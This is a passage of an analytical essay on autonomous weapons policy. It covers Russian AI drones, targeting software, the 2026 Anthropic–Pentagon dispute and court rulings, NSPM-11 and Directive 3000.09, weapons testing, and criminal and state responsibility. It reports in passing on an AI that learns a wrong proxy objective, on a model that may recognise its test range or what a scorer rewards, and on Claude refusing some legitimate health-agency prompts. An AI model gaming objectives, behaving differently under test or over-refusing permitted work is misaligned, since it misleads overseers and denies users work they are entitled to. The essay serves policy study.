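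The experts believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where the software would pick the exact point to attack. The Insider reports that the drone instead failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station and exploded nearby. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) likewise says it crashed into a wall.

The missing antennas show that nobody was steering, but nobody steers a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates either. The list of targets is more telling, because a missile with fixed coordinates does not need one. The list shows what the software could look for, but not whether it had picked a target, or which one, when the drone hit the building. The investigation also has gaps. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones from these attacks, and the wreckage of the one that killed three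 people does not appear in the article.

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts consider these the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. That may be true of the last part of the flight, but a person had already chosen to attack a petrol station in a city. The software does not seem to have chosen the three people or the place where they died. They died because the drone could not get past a building. This is about as close as the public record comes to a documented case of such a weapon meeting an unforeseen situation, and the situation was an ordinary one that the drone failed to solve.

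Ukraine is working on similar weapons. Its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in July 2026 that its forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no deaths from these tests. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* cites a Wall Street Journal account of three Ukrainian drones that flew towards a Russian position and coordinated the timing of their strike. Coordinating timing is much easier than choosing a target. Thomas (2026), in *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports*, cites a report in The Atlantic in which two anonymous sources described drones that could identify targets despite jamming. Preparations reportedly stopped in July, and a Ukrainian presidential official denied that the project had ever existed.

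### What nobody has counted

None of these accounts includes a measured hit rate or a figure for how often a weapon's software picked the wrong target. Launch numbers can't replace those figures. At 30 to 50 a day, Russia would have launched 900 to 1,500 V2Us in a month, but the detailed account from that period covers seven of them. Calculating an error rate would require knowing what the other drones hit and which buses and ambulances they correctly left alone.

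The wreckage is also a skewed sample, because a drone that works destroys much of the evidence when it explodes. Examiners therefore learn most from drones that failed to detonate. They can see what the designers installed, but they can tell little about how well it performs when everything works.

The Zaporizhzhia computers were readable, so experts could in principle measure part of this by running the recovered software on a few thousand pictures of petrol stations, buses and army trucks and counting its mistakes. The published accounts mention no such test. The results would have the usual limits of a test, but they would be far better evidence than the absence of an antenna. Russia's developers presumably have their own figures, but they have no obvious reason to publish them.

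### Software that assigns the targets

The July paper from CSIS argues that people who look for autonomy on the drone itself miss where the choice of targets is moving. A strike by a single small drone still takes three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides on the attack. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of around 400 types, and needs software to keep track of them.

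Ukraine's main system is Delta, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. Delta now combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians. It also keeps drones out of each other's way, helps to distinguish friendly forces from enemy ones, and carries live video that AI helps to analyse. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod, and its drone units already use another system, Glaz/Groza. CSIS expects this kind of software to select targets and decide when to strike them and which weapons to use, soon without a person in the loop. It wants the US definition of an autonomous weapon to cover such software. This use is still a forecast, because a commander makes the decision in the typical mission CSIS describes.

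"Optimal" would have a much more literal meaning here than on a single drone. CSIS gives no formula, but matching drones to targets is a standard mathematical task known as the assignment problem. People give each target a value, the software estimates each drone's chance of hitting it, and the best assignment is the one with the highest total:

total score = sum, over all drones sent, of (value of the drone's target × its chance of hitting that target)

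Take an invented case with two drones, each of which can attack one target. The cells show value times chance of a hit.

| | Radar (100 points) | Gun (80 points) | Lorry listed as a missile launcher (150 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 | 80 × 0.8 = 64 | 150 × 0.9 = 135 |
| Drone 2 | 100 × 0.8 = 80 | 80 × 0.4 = 32 | 150 × 0.8 = 120 |

Before the lorry appears on the map, there are two ways to attack both targets. Sending drone 1 to the radar and drone 2 to the gun scores 122. Swapping them scores 144, so the software sends drone 1 to the gun, although the radar is drone 1's best target. Neither drone could have worked this out without knowing about the other.

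Then somebody's report, or an image classifier, wrongly enters a farmer's grain lorry as a missile launcher. The best assignment is now drone 1 to the lorry and drone 2 to the radar, with a total of 215. Drone 1 flies to its assigned position and hits the lorry. An inspector who examined only the drone would find that it had followed its instructions and had negligible autonomy. The software also found the optimal solution for the data it had. The mistake was in one entry on a shared map, and every drone that takes its orders from that map could be misdirected by it. If the faulty classifier were on board a single V2U instead, the damage would be limited to one warhead.

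A commander could still approve each pairing, and would have a fair chance of catching the lorry if the screen showed a clear picture of it. But if the software proposes 300 pairings an hour, one person has only 12 seconds for each. Those conditions encourage people to agree with the machine out of habit, and that habit killed the crew of the Tornado. The commander also could not check whether the plan as a whole was the best one, because the number of ways to assign 50 drones to 50 targets has 65 digits. Software can find the highest-scoring assignment in well under a second, so the commander would have to trust the arithmetic and concentrate on the entries.

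The point values need at least as much attention as the map. Whoever sets a launcher at 150 points and a gun at 80 influences every later assignment, probably without knowing which lorry in which village will top the list. Like the radar drone's formula, this one has no term for people near the target.

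## The US policy changes of 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts the clause cannot set its own limits on what the armed forces do with its software. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, refused to allow two uses. One was lethal autonomous warfare, for which Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough. The dispute reached two courts. In June President Trump signed a memorandum that covers part of the dispute and orders a rewrite of Directive 3000.09.

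The law of war prohibits indiscriminate attacks but sets no maximum error rate, so software that mistakes one ambulance in 200 for a missile launcher might be lawful in some circumstances. The main obstacle to putting such software in a weapon is the directive, which requires tests and senior reviews. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress, so a supplier that gives up its own restrictions is relying on the Pentagon to keep its rules strict.

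### Anthropic's refusal

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, details the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

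Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the point for months in e-mails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that the limits reflected knowledge of how "these particular models behave", including their edge cases and failure modes, rather than second-guessing of the military. In a public statement on 26 February, he said some uses were beyond what "today's technology can safely and reliably do".

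This argument applies to current models, so better models could make it obsolete. It would be strongest with a measured error rate on a military task, but Anthropic is badly placed to supply one because it cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude. A good test result might not have ended the dispute, because the company also stated that removing the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

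Hegseth mainly objected that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", which he said belong to elected leaders and the commanders under them. At a meeting on 24 February he called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. Michael also reported that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception, though a commander facing incoming missiles could not wait for such a call.

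The Pentagon also has a good practical case. If five suppliers each set different limits, a commander has to know which limits apply to the software in each system, and may find out too late. A contractual ban doesn't make a weapon safer if the company cannot enforce it, and Anthropic had no way to enforce its own. The Pentagon is also the only party that can test a model inside a particular weapon.

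But a company does not gain control of an operation by declining to sell something for a purpose. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. If the two sides could not agree on reliability, the obvious solution was for the Pentagon to buy and test a different model.

### The Pentagon's measures

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

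Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products that afternoon, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove the company's products.

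In his four-page justification, Michael described Claude as a "black box" that a hostile company could disable or alter during a war. He also warned of "drift", in which the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In court, Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic has to train a replacement to update it. Before using each replacement, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models.

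The government then argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged replacement. That is possible in principle, but Lin pointed out that many other software suppliers could do the same.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
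|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | blocked the measures in March | refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, violating the constitutional right to free speech, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law in this case concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and Lin saw no basis for expecting Anthropic to do so. A day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin also blocked Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

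The appeals court gave the Pentagon much more latitude. Its April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), identified Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses as the reason for the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority later rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail.

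Katsas is also concerned about reliability, but fears that a model will fail to act when needed, whereas Anthropic fears that it will take actions it shouldn't. Both failures are plausible in untested situations. Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed Claude, but training can make a model refuse a legitimate request that resembles a forbidden one. Something like this happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, when Claude refused some of its prompts. No malice was involved, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one built for national security. Still, a refusal that would delay a health agency's work by an afternoon could leave a warship undefended against a missile.

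Removing Anthropic's restrictions from the contract would not necessarily remove refusals that come from the model's training. The Pentagon would have to test for these refusals, just as it would have to test for mistaken attacks.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the government. Unless it also reverses this ruling, the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of military contracts. Neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough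 for an autonomous weapon.

### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. It replaces a Biden administration memorandum and applies to all AI in national security, from translation software to weapons. It requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to test AI rigorously. According to Breaking Defense, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's former AI centre, said that the memorandum was not "a dramatic break" and that it emphasised the right things about testing.

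NSPM-11 largely adopts the Pentagon's position on suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or disable, degrade or secretly modify it. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. Evidence in the California case indicated that Anthropic already had no technical means of disabling Claude. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a contract that bans a particular use, because the software would still work but a government that obeyed the contract could not use it for that purpose.

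NSPM-11 also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Reliability means performing as required "under given conditions", the ordinary engineering sense. The other three properties matter more for unforeseen situations. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to the hypothetical drone that learned to burn generator trucks because this kept enemy radars silent.

| Property | Definition in NSPM-11 | The drone that hunts trucks |
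|---|---|---|
| Robustness | keeps up "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions" | Yes, if performance means silent radars: it copes when crews switch them off |
| Steerability | people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues "a given set of objectives" | On paper, yes: it pursues the objective its designers wrote |
| Controllability | people can monitor its operation and outcomes and correct it as needed | Only while it has a radio link and somebody notices the trucks |

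The drone does rather well under these definitions, which shows the risk of relying on them. Robustness and steerability both depend on the performance measure or objective that someone specified, and in this case the designers specified the wrong one. Even a person monitoring outcomes might see only that the radars had gone silent.

### Compared with the definition of 2011

In 2011 the Department of Defense said in one sentence that people set the goal, and that the system pursues it in unforeseen situations and finds the optimal solution. NSPM-11 defines these separately. This is a clear improvement, because a weapon can perform well in strange conditions while pursuing the wrong objective, and separate definitions let a tester record both the success and the fault.

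The claim about performance is also much more modest, since the weapon could maintain "a level of performance" that is low. The definition of steerability, however, omits the human from the "human-directed goal" and does not specify who gives the objectives. This is probably harmless because other parts of NSPM-11 require AI to respect the chain of command, but people will quote the definition on its own, so it should have included the human. Controllability has no counterpart in the 2011 sentence, but a system that always found the optimal solution would never need correcting.

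Robustness could also work against the directive. Since 2023, the directive has required limits on time and area that keep a weapon in the conditions it was designed for, while a robust weapon should keep performing outside them. The two requirements are compatible if robustness is a reserve for accidents, such as wind blowing a drone into the next valley, but they conflict if a commander treats a good robustness score as permission to send the drone there.

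### What tests would show

A robustness test has to push the weapon past its intended conditions and measure how quickly its performance declines. Choosing what to count is difficult. Suppose two drones built to attack radars in clear weather each make 100 test flights in thick fog. One attacks 90 times, hitting a radar 60 times and the wrong object 30 times. The other attacks only 20 times, hitting a radar 18 times and the wrong object twice. The first drone is far more robust if testers count radars destroyed, but the second is more robust if they count wrong attacks. Testers should give a weapon credit for breaking off an attack when it cannot see properly, because otherwise developers will have a reason to build weapons that attack anyway.

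To check steerability, testers could change the objective and see whether the behaviour changes with it. They might order the truck-hunting drone to silence radars as before but leave all vehicles alone. If the radar is transmitting, the drone attacks it under both sets of orders, so even a thousand apparently successful flights of this kind would not show whether it follows the new orders. Testers would need flights in which the radar is off and a truck stands beside it.

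Even if the drone did well there, testers would learn little about its "internal behavior". It might leave trucks alone because it has learned the new objective, or because it has learned to recognise the test range. A trained policy has no readable formula to check, so testers would need many different ranges, or methods for examining the network itself. The problem is harder still with language models that work out what a scorer rewards.

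Testing controllability means testing the operator as well. Testers could introduce a fault when the operator does not expect it and time the response. A drone flying at 40 metres per second covers a kilometre in 25 seconds. If the operator takes 20 seconds to notice the drone has turned towards a truck and 5 more to recall it, the recall comes in time if the truck was 1.5 kilometres away when the drone turned, but too late if it was 800 metres away. An operator watching six drones will probably need longer than one watching a single drone who knows a test is under way.

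A weapon could pass all three tests and still lack the three properties together, because jamming both takes it outside its intended conditions and prevents anyone from correcting it. Testers would have to combine the conditions. Four kinds of terrain and weather, three sets of objectives and three states of the radio link make 36 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1 percent takes about 300 flights without a failure, so testing every combination to that standard takes about 10,800 flights. Testing the ten conditions one at a time takes about 3,000, but would miss a drone that handles fog, new orders and a lost link separately but fails when they occur together.

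Most of these flights would have to be simulated. NSPM-11 gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, for publication "where appropriate". It also called for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The methods will matter more than the definitions, which contain no numbers, so a developer can claim all three properties for almost any weapon until somebody sets a required score.

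### The overdue update of Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. No new text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is apparently still in force, with its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and its senior reviews.

The delay could be innocent, because ninety days is very little time to rewrite a policy that affects every armed service. The first two versions were ten years apart. NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters, so some of the changes may never become public.

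The instruction says little about the new text, except that it should call for the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and be consistent with the rest of the memorandum. NSPM-11 never mentions human judgment over the use of force, the central idea of the directive, and refers to "appropriate human oversight" only to accuse competitors of neglecting it. The Pentagon may still keep the requirement for human judgment, since a general memorandum need not repeat every rule, but NSPM-11 does not explicitly oblige it to.

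After the update, the Pentagon must review the directive every year. Annual reviews suit a technology that changes this fast, and could correct a bad rule before it has applied for a decade. They also make the rules less stable. The testing standard for a weapon that takes four years to develop might be revised four times during development, and each revision gives developers another chance to ask for an easier standard.

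### Friendly fire and shorter tests

A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, US senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the planned update. In the letter, published by Senator Gallego's office (2026), he posed six questions and requested answers by 26 June. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons or by AI target recommendations. He also asked about civilians in countries that host US forces, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body working on such weapons, has staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

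Gallego's least familiar concern is that an enemy might cause such accidents on purpose. US forces depend on allies for bases and the right to fly over their territory, and an ally whose citizens die in an American accident might withdraw both. The British Tornado's transponder failed by chance in 2003, but an enemy who learned how to make a friendly aircraft look like a missile could cause the same result. The enemy might gain more from the quarrel afterwards than from the loss of the aircraft. Testers who look only for accidental failures would miss this risk.

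Gallego also asked about an update that "compresses" testing. A programme cut from twelve weeks to four at the same pace completes a third of the trials. If none of them fails, the highest failure rate consistent with the results is three times what it would be after twelve weeks without a failure. Testers could make up the lost trials by flying more often, but four weeks of testing in June will not show how well the weapon recognises vehicles in snow.

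### The defence bill

Congress can make rules that the Pentagon cannot rewrite, usually in the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) approved its version of the 2027 bill in June, with provisions on human responsibility, and the House of Representatives passed its own in July. On 8 December the committee's leaders released a negotiated text. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers released versions that day and still differed on some points.

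The Senate panel's provisions will bind the Pentagon only if both chambers pass them and the president signs the bill. This matters more than usual because the directive is due for a rewrite and then yearly reviews. If the law made a named person responsible for each use of an autonomous weapon, no later version of the directive could remove that duty.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains a section on standards for networked autonomous weapons that destroy small drones. The Pentagon often exempts this kind of defensive weapon from senior review, so standards set by Congress could fill a gap.

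### Counting targeting software as a weapon

CSIS's proposal to count targeting software as an autonomous weapon addresses a gap in the Pentagon's current definition. Under that definition, the drone would have been semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review if a commander had approved its match with the grain lorry. The targeting software by itself would not have counted as a weapon because it fired nothing.

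If nobody approved the matches, the software and the drones together would arguably already be an autonomous weapon system. CSIS's proposal would therefore make the most difference when a person approves the software's choices but has too little time to check them. Reviewers would have to examine the point values and the shared map as well as the drones.

It is difficult to decide which software the review should cover. Digital maps and programs that forecast the weather or count the remaining ammunition all influence which targets a commander chooses. If all of these needed a senior review after every important change, and developers updated them weekly, the reviewers would soon be approving changes without reading them. A narrower rule could cover only software that names a specific target and assigns a weapon to it. That rule would cover the program that chose the lorry but not the map,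 which contained the false entry. The reviewers would at least have a reason to ask how the program checks the map's entries.

Gallego's question about recommended targets suggests some congressional interest. The Pentagon could adopt the proposal in the overdue update without a new law.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new headquarters for drones and other uncrewed systems. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the twelfth US combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that direct military operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service will also set up its own component.

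Vincent (2026) obtained the command's timetable, dated 30 November, and describes it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The planners want to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The command is supposed to unite scattered drone programmes and "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". It is also supposed to win the "cost exchange", meaning to force the enemy to spend more on each exchange of fire than the United States does.

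A single command could make these weapons safer. The planners set 4 December as the date for directing the services on robotics career fields, which would give the armed forces people who work with such machines for years. The Patriot crews of 2003 had far too little training of this kind. The command could also collect failure reports from every service, so the Navy would learn about a fault the Army had already found.

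However, the mission is about speed, numbers and cost. If its superiors judge the command by how many drones it fields, it will be under pressure to treat lengthy testing as a delay. Someone outside the command should therefore decide whether a weapon has passed. Under the 2023 directive, senior officials in Washington do this for many autonomous weapons, but the planned command would have "service-like authorities", which could include buying and developing its own equipment. It is unclear from the announcement how those powers would fit with the reviews.

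Creating a combatant command requires authorisation from Congress, and the planners have until the end of December to discuss the powers they want. If Congress does not pass a law, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the timetable. Much of the command could therefore begin work under powers he already has as defence secretary.

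## Who is responsible for a strike that nobody planned

Even if a law named one responsible person for every use of an autonomous weapon, courts would still have to decide what that person had done wrong. A case Tan described in Just Security in July 2026 shows how hard this can be. Aerial reconnaissance detects a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm to destroy it. The tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. Tan thinks it is uncertain whether the swarm may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If the swarm broke the law of war while doing so, it would also be unclear whether the commander who approved the attack was responsible.

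US policy is part of the difficulty. It lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, and a scattered formation may no longer be such a group. The law of war has no equivalent rule. An enemy tank is a lawful target whether it is in a formation or alone, unless its crew is surrendering. If the swarm destroyed only tanks, the brigade might have broken a Pentagon rule without breaking international law.

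Suppose the swarm also hits a civilian vehicle. In this invented ending, the commander has set a search area of ten by ten kilometres, and all eight tanks are still inside it. One drone finds a lorry carrying an excavator, mistakes the excavator for a tank because of its tracks and long arm, and kills the two people in the cab.

The scattering made this mistake much more likely. Suppose the software mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks. Around the intact formation, the drones would have examined perhaps two civilian vehicles, with a 2 percent chance of mistaking at least one for a tank. The whole search area contains 200 civilian vehicles, which raises the chance to 87 percent. The commander therefore approved an attack with a 2 percent risk and the swarm carried out one with an 87 percent risk, although the software's accuracy had not changed.

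### Intent and recklessness

A war crime consists of a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. Killing a civilian by honest mistake is therefore not a war crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted intent or recklessness for many war crimes. People are reckless if they are not certain that something will happen but accept that it may. Ordinary negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would, is not enough.

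The statute of the International Criminal Court is stricter. Unless another rule applies, the accused must have meant to cause the result or have known that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) reports an argument that this standard could cover someone who trains a system in one environment and uses it in another where it predictably fails.

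A commander who knew about the 87 percent risk and let the swarm search anyway would look reckless. People could disagree about whether 87 percent also means that something "will occur". But both tests depend on what the commander knew, and nobody has yet told the commander these percentages.

### The operator

The operator launched the swarm on the commander's orders. To convict the operator of a war crime, a prosecutor would have to prove that the operator wanted to hit civilians or knowingly accepted a serious risk of it. An operator who believed that the swarm would attack only the tanks did neither.

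The law of war also requires attackers to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If the operator had a clear picture of the lorry and thirty seconds to recall the drone, letting it continue could be a crime. If jamming had cut the video, it would not have become apparent to the operator that the lorry was not military. The case of an operator watching twelve video feeds is in between, and a court would need to know which feed was on the screen.

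National law can be stricter than international law. US military law also punishes culpable negligence that causes an unlawful death, so an American court martial could convict an operator whom an international court would acquit.

### The commander who approved the attack

The commander ordered the attack, so the most direct approach is to apply the same test of intent or recklessness to that order. Coco imagines a general who lets an autonomous weapon operate in a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and the weapon then destroys a school. That general is far easier to prosecute than a commander using the swarm for the first time. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that the delay between approval and attack lets a commander deny knowing what the system would do.

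The law may even give commanders a reason not to investigate. After the first lorry, the commander could order an inquiry. If it found the 87 percent risk, sending the swarm on another such search would be reckless. Without an inquiry, the commander would know only of one accident, which might have been bad luck. *I Plead Ignorance* (2026) models how users' state of mind changes after they learn of an incident, and finds this incentive. An army could weaken it by requiring an inquiry after every suspected civilian death and punishing commanders who fail to hold one.

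Prosecutors might also try command responsibility, under which superiors can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the doctrine's modern form to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. The US Supreme Court let Yamashita's conviction stand although no direct evidence linked him to his troops' crimes. Later tribunals rejected such automatic guilt. They require that a subordinate committed a crime and that the superior had effective control over the subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

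*Mind the Gap* (Human Rights Watch, 2015) explains why these conditions, which fit soldiers, fit machines badly. A drone has no intentions, so it cannot commit the crime for which the commander would have to answer, and punishing it would be pointless. The commander may lose control of it when the radio link fails or when it acts too fast for anyone to intervene. It is also unclear what would give the commander reason to know that it would act unlawfully. *Mind the Gap* asks whether one robot's unlawful act is a warning about that robot only or about every robot with the same program. For identical software, the sensible answer is every copy, which could make a warning easier to prove than with soldiers, who differ from one another.

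Spadaro, in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, objects to the whole comparison, arguing that command responsibility assumes a relationship between people and that controlling a subordinate differs from controlling a weapon. The objection is persuasive, because a commander who sends a swarm is using a weapon, much like one who orders an artillery barrage. A court can judge that decision without treating the drone as a disobedient soldier. Command responsibility would still apply to the people involved, for example if the operator deliberately let the drone hit the lorry and the commander learned of it and did nothing.

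In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose adapting command responsibility and the rules on accessories to cover crimes committed through AI. Such a change could easily go too far. If prosecutors no longer had to prove that a subordinate committed a crime, the result could be a new crime of careless use. Careless mistakes are common in war, and a court would struggle to explain why a careless drone attack was a war crime when an equally careless artillery attack was not.

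### The officials and the developer

The officials approved the swarm years before the attack and had never heard of this valley. To convict them, a prosecutor would need to show that they intended such attacks, knowingly helped somebody to commit them or, where the law allows it, accepted a serious risk of them. If the test report showed that the software confuses excavators with tanks and they approved the swarm for use near building sites anyway, the prosecutor might have a case. The officials would have a good defence if the report covered only attacks on formations and they approved the swarm only for those.

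A similar test applies to the developer. An engineer who deliberately trained the software to attack lorries would be guilty, but one who forgot to include excavators in the training pictures would not have committed a war crime. Coco calls the general difficulty the "problem of many hands". One team may have collected the pictures, another trained the software and a third set the confidence level required for an attack. Together, their decisions can lead to a driver's death even if each one was reasonable.

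Relatives of the dead could try to sue for negligence, where the standard of proof is lower, but in the United States they would probably fail. According to Human Rights Watch, the US military is immune from suits over combat in wartime, acts in foreign countries and policy decisions, which would probably include its choice of weapons. Contractors are immune if they followed the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead it. A company that hid the problem with excavators would lose that immunity but keep another that covers acts in wartime.

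### The state

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. This legal test does not normally require a guilty state of mind, so a state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty.

The state's responsibility is easy to establish here. The brigade is an organ of the state, and under Article 4 of the international rules on state responsibility, an organ's conduct counts as the state's own. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* applies this rule to autonomous systems fielded by a military cyber command, regardless of who or what carried out the action. The same reasoning applies to drones. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) notes that the UN talks on autonomous weapons have reaffirmed that states remain responsible for the AI they use in war.

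The second part is harder. Attackers must do everything feasible to check that their targets are military. The brigade relied on a twenty-minute-old sighting and let the swarm search an area containing 200 civilian vehicles. If it could have looked again, it probably breached that duty, and the state would owe reparation. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) examines state responsibility for both developing and using such weapons, so a state that tested the swarm badly might be at fault even before anyone launched it.

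But if the brigade took every feasible precaution and the drone still hit the lorry, there may be no breach, and the state would then owe the families nothing under this rule. Even where there is a breach, outsiders may be unable to prove it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* warns that a state can have all the evidence it needs internally and disclose none of it at home.

### What a weapons review can certify

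The weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I must determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the review must come before anyone uses the weapon. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) says the United States has conducted such reviews as a matter of policy since 1974. It distinguishes this legal review from the senior review under Directive 3000.09 and from testing, which supplies evidence for both.

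A legal review can establish that armed forces could use the swarm lawfully in certain ways. Reviewers might approve a software version for attacks on tank formations in open country after seeing test results for that use. They cannot certify that every later attack will be lawful, because that depends on who is nearby and what the commander knows. Reviews of rifles have the same limit, but the swarm, unlike a rifle, searches for targets after someone launches it.

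One way the swarm's behaviour can change after approval is through retraining. Testers then have to examine the software again, which, according to Wood and Hamilton, can take longer than developing the next version. If engineers retrain the swarm every week and a review takes a month, testers will finish each review about four versions behind.

The second way requires no change to the software, and the lorry case is an example. The swarm went from attacking a formation to hunting single vehicles among civilian traffic. That is arguably a new method of warfare and needs its own review, even though the code is the same. Reviewers could approve the swarm only for stated conditions, such as at least five tanks within 500 metres of each other, and require it to stop when those conditions no longer hold. They would have to anticipate that formations scatter, which any tank officer knows.

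Wood and Hamilton want the review to run alongside development, with legal and operational advisers working inside defence companies. While the design is still easy to change, an adviser might ask what the swarm does when a formation scatters. But the companies could choose whether to ask for advice, and an adviser who has helped design a weapon for two years may be reluctant to find fault with it. The proposal makes most sense if someone other than these advisers conducts the final review.

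### The responsibility gap as an argument

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly answer, because nobody intended, foresaw or controlled it. Philosophers and campaigners have used the idea to argue against autonomous weapons. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can fairly answer for the people killed in it.
2. People can fairly answer only for what they could foresee and control.
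3. Nobody can foresee or control some of the attacks that an autonomous weapon will make.
4. The weapon cannot answer for them itself.
5. Therefore nobody can fairly answer for the people killed in those attacks, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) supplied the premises about control and unpredictability, though for learning machines in general. One of its examples is a lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and machines that learn by trial and error cannot avoid errors. Giving up such machines seemed unrealistic to Matthias, who concluded that morality and law had to deal with the gap.

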